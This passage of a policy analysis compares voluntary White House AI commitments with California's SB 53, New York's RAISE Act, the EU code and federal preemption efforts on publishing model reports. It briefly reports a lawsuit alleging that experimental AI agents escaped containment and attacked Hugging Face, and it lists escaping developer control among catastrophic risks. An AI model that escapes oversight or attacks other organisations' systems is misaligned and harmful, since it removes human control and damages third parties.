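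Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under their safety framework. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

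Under California's law, a developer can comply by publishing the required information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card". Legislators did not need to invent a new document because developers were already publishing one that could hold this information.

A developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for five years. This makes it easier to tell a withheld result from a test that never took place than it was under the White House promise.

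Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, and only large developers can be fined. The maximum is $1 million per violation. A smaller frontier developer that skips its report breaks the law but owes no fine under this provision. For a large developer, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the fine alone is unlikely to delay a valuable launch. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may worry developers' lawyers more, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

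In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an attack by AI agents, not over a missing report. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of failing to contain experimental models, which attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that July. Its title page cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of misleading customers and the public about its safeguards. Kelley Drye had suggested using consumer law in a similar way against companies that broke their White House commitments.

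### New York's version

Amendments made New York's RAISE Act much like California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the first version would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity".

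New York's final law "closely tracks" California's in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers have to publish a safety framework, and AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* also lists a transparency report that, like California's, gives basic facts about a model's release date, languages and output. Unlike California's law, New York's lets the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules, so New York could later require more detail without a new law.

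New York's law is not yet in force, so it cannot have required any of the reports published so far. A company may still have had the law in mind when it published one. Law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* advises developers to start preparing for the transparency duties before January 2027.

### Federal attempts to limit state laws

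Donald Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order puts pressure on states, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. The federal government generally needs an act of Congress or a victory in court to displace one.

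In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft House bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. It would require model cards and independent audits under uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Senate negotiators were working on a tougher bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state laws, but they had published no text by 14 September (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

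Three days later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Federal politicians had therefore made it uncertain how long the state laws would last, but they had not replaced them. A national law like the FRONTIER Act would also replace the states' legal duties to publish model cards with a national one.

### The laws compared with the White House promise

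| | White House promise | EU AI Act and code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | On signing, from July 2023 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for a report | None | Assessment before the model goes on the market | At or before deployment | Largely follows California |
| Models covered | Above the industry frontier (July text) or the company's own best (September text) | Mainly those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Frontier models, defined by computing power |
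| Main audience | The public | The AI Office, with a summary for the public where necessary | The public | The public |
| Penalty | None | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Civil penalties |

The deadlines are probably the most important change. The White House commitments set no deadline for publishing, so Google could deny breaking its promise after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card. California's law ties the deadline to deployment, which it defines as making a model available to others for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google would have struggled to claim that exception by calling the release experimental when the model was available to hundreds of millions of free users. The price of OpenAI's $200 plan would not have exempted models released on it either.

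Counting computing power also removes the argument over what "frontier" means. OpenAI could not claim that a model like GPT-4.1 is exempt because another of its models scored better. But outsiders often can't check the count, because developers rarely disclose how much they used. California's legislators seem to have noticed this problem, since they told the state's Department of Technology to consider in its annual review of the definitions whether people outside a company can verify which models are covered.

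GPT-5.4 Pro shows a gap in this approach. OpenAI released it in March 2026, when California's law was already in force. Mahajan and a co-author came to think that Pro is the standard model with more computing power for each answer. If they are right, OpenAI did no extra training, and the law would have required a separate report only if Pro counted as a "substantially modified version", which the law does not define.

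The White House promise covers more than California's law, which doesn't require developers to report on a model's general limitations or on bias. Anthropic's September 2026 card goes beyond both, with 67 pages on model welfare and capabilities. Legal duty can explain why a severe-risk section appears on launch day, but not most of the card's length.

### Two effects of one cause

Reports published under these laws can't be credited to the promises alone. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it had made a promise to the White House, had legal duties in California and Europe, and faced rivals that publish cards. Any one of these might have been enough to make it publish a report. A document's wording may not show which one led to it, because the same text can serve several purposes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), for instance, draws on the EU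 code, California's law and features common to companies' voluntary frameworks.

The best period for studying the White House promise is therefore July 2023 to August 2025, before any of these duties applied. But developers may have written reports during that period because they expected a law. Suppose that in July 2023 Alder's lawyers think a law on model reports is about three years away. They advise the company to sign the White House promise, since signatories may have more say over the law, and to publish a report soon, since the staff will need the practice. Alder signs in July and publishes in September. The lawyers would have advised publishing even without the promise, but the order of events makes the promise look like the cause.

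It was reasonable at the time to expect a law. On 14 June 2023, five weeks before the White House signing, the European Parliament voted for duties on developers of foundation models, including technical documentation. The White House presented the promises as an interim step before government action. Some companies told Ema and colleagues that they filed Hiroshima reports partly to influence future rules.

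The events of 2026 also fit this pattern. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors proposed independent audits in July, and in September six companies signed a White House document centred on them. The companies may have promised what they expected to have to do anyway. The bill and the promise could also have a common cause, such as alarm about AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems.

Expected regulation explains the earliest system cards less well. OpenAI began recruiting outside testers for GPT-4 in August 2022, and the European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules specifically for general-purpose models.

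The idea that developers published reports in anticipation of European law also fits the first half of 2025 poorly. They should have become more punctual as August approached, but OpenAI, Google and xAI released four important models between February and July with late reports or none. The legal duties covered only new models from 2 August, which could explain why developers didn't hurry, but companies that waited for that date weren't publishing early because they expected the law.

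xAI is the best candidate for a company that the law changed. It published no model report for 15 months after signing in Seoul, then issued its first card less than three weeks after the European duties began. The law probably didn't require that particular card yet, because Grok 4 had come out in July, but xAI may have been getting ready for its next models. Criticism from rivals could also explain the timing. Even so, European law explains xAI's change better than the Seoul promise does.

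### Whether the promises shaped the laws

The promises might have worked indirectly, by giving legislators an example to copy. If so, the White House or Seoul promises would still be a partial cause of some of the reports the law now requires.

California's legislators gave the government-brokered promises little credit in SB 53. They found that developers had voluntarily begun publishing safety frameworks, but that finding doesn't mention the Seoul commitments and isn't about system cards. The only source of policy ideas they named in the bill was a working group on frontier models.

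Official analyses of the bill give a similar history. According to the California State Assembly, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and convened the working group, and SB 53 was meant to carry out the group's recommendations. An analysis from the California Legislature names the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's source. Neither account gives the promises a role, though the working group or the advocates could have borrowed from them.

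New York's law draws even more clearly on an earlier one. When Hochul signed it, she said that it "builds on California's recently adopted framework", as quoted by Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

The recitals of the EU code's safety chapter refer to the AI Act and other EU law but to none of the promises. The Act did require the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when organising the code, which could include the G7's code of conduct. Samwald and colleagues also mention the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which grew out of the Seoul summit. This shows that the drafters knew of the summit's work, but not that they used the companies' commitments.

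The texts of the California law and the EU code offer better evidence of influence from Seoul. California requires a large developer's framework to cover the main subjects of the Seoul commitments, including risk thresholds, safeguards, internal responsibilities and the role of outsiders. The EU code has a similar list and also requires a description of whether and how "input from external actors, including governments," affects the decision to proceed with a model, which resembles paragraph VIII of the Seoul text.

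These similarities are too close to be chance, but the drafters may have taken the list from companies' published frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks by the end of 2023, before the Seoul summit. Most likely, the Seoul text drew on those early frameworks, more companies then wrote frameworks based on the Seoul text, and the laws drew on those. Nobody can say whether the laws would look different without the Seoul text.

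There is less evidence that the White House promise shaped the laws on model reports. Its most distinctive requests, such as the discussion of societal risks, are missing from the California report. Legislators in California and Brussels also did not use its scope clauses, choosing instead to define scope by computing power. The promise may still have helped by keeping system cards in use until legislators could point to them, as they did in SB 53. That depends on whether the promise kept companies publishing.

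The laws may also spread model reporting further than the promises could. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the practices in the EU code may shape what people expect of frontier developers around the world.

### Whether the White House commitments have expired

The White House commitments were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Since the promise was made to the US government, the more natural reading is that only federal regulations count. None had come into force by mid-September 2026, when Congress was still considering its bills.

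It would be hard to call state or European law substantially the same as the promises, though a company could argue that either counts. SB 53 is narrower than the reporting promise, and it doesn't cover the signatories' promises to use AI on society's greatest challenges. The EU's rules are wider, but most of what developers report under them goes to officials, and the point of the sixth commitment was to report to the public.

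The argument that law has replaced the promises is weakest for smaller signatories. Stability AI and Cohere probably train their models with much less computing power than the threshold in California's SB 53, and if so, the law doesn't require them to publish a transparency report. If either released a new flagship without a safety report, its critics in the United States would still have to rely on what it promised in September 2023.
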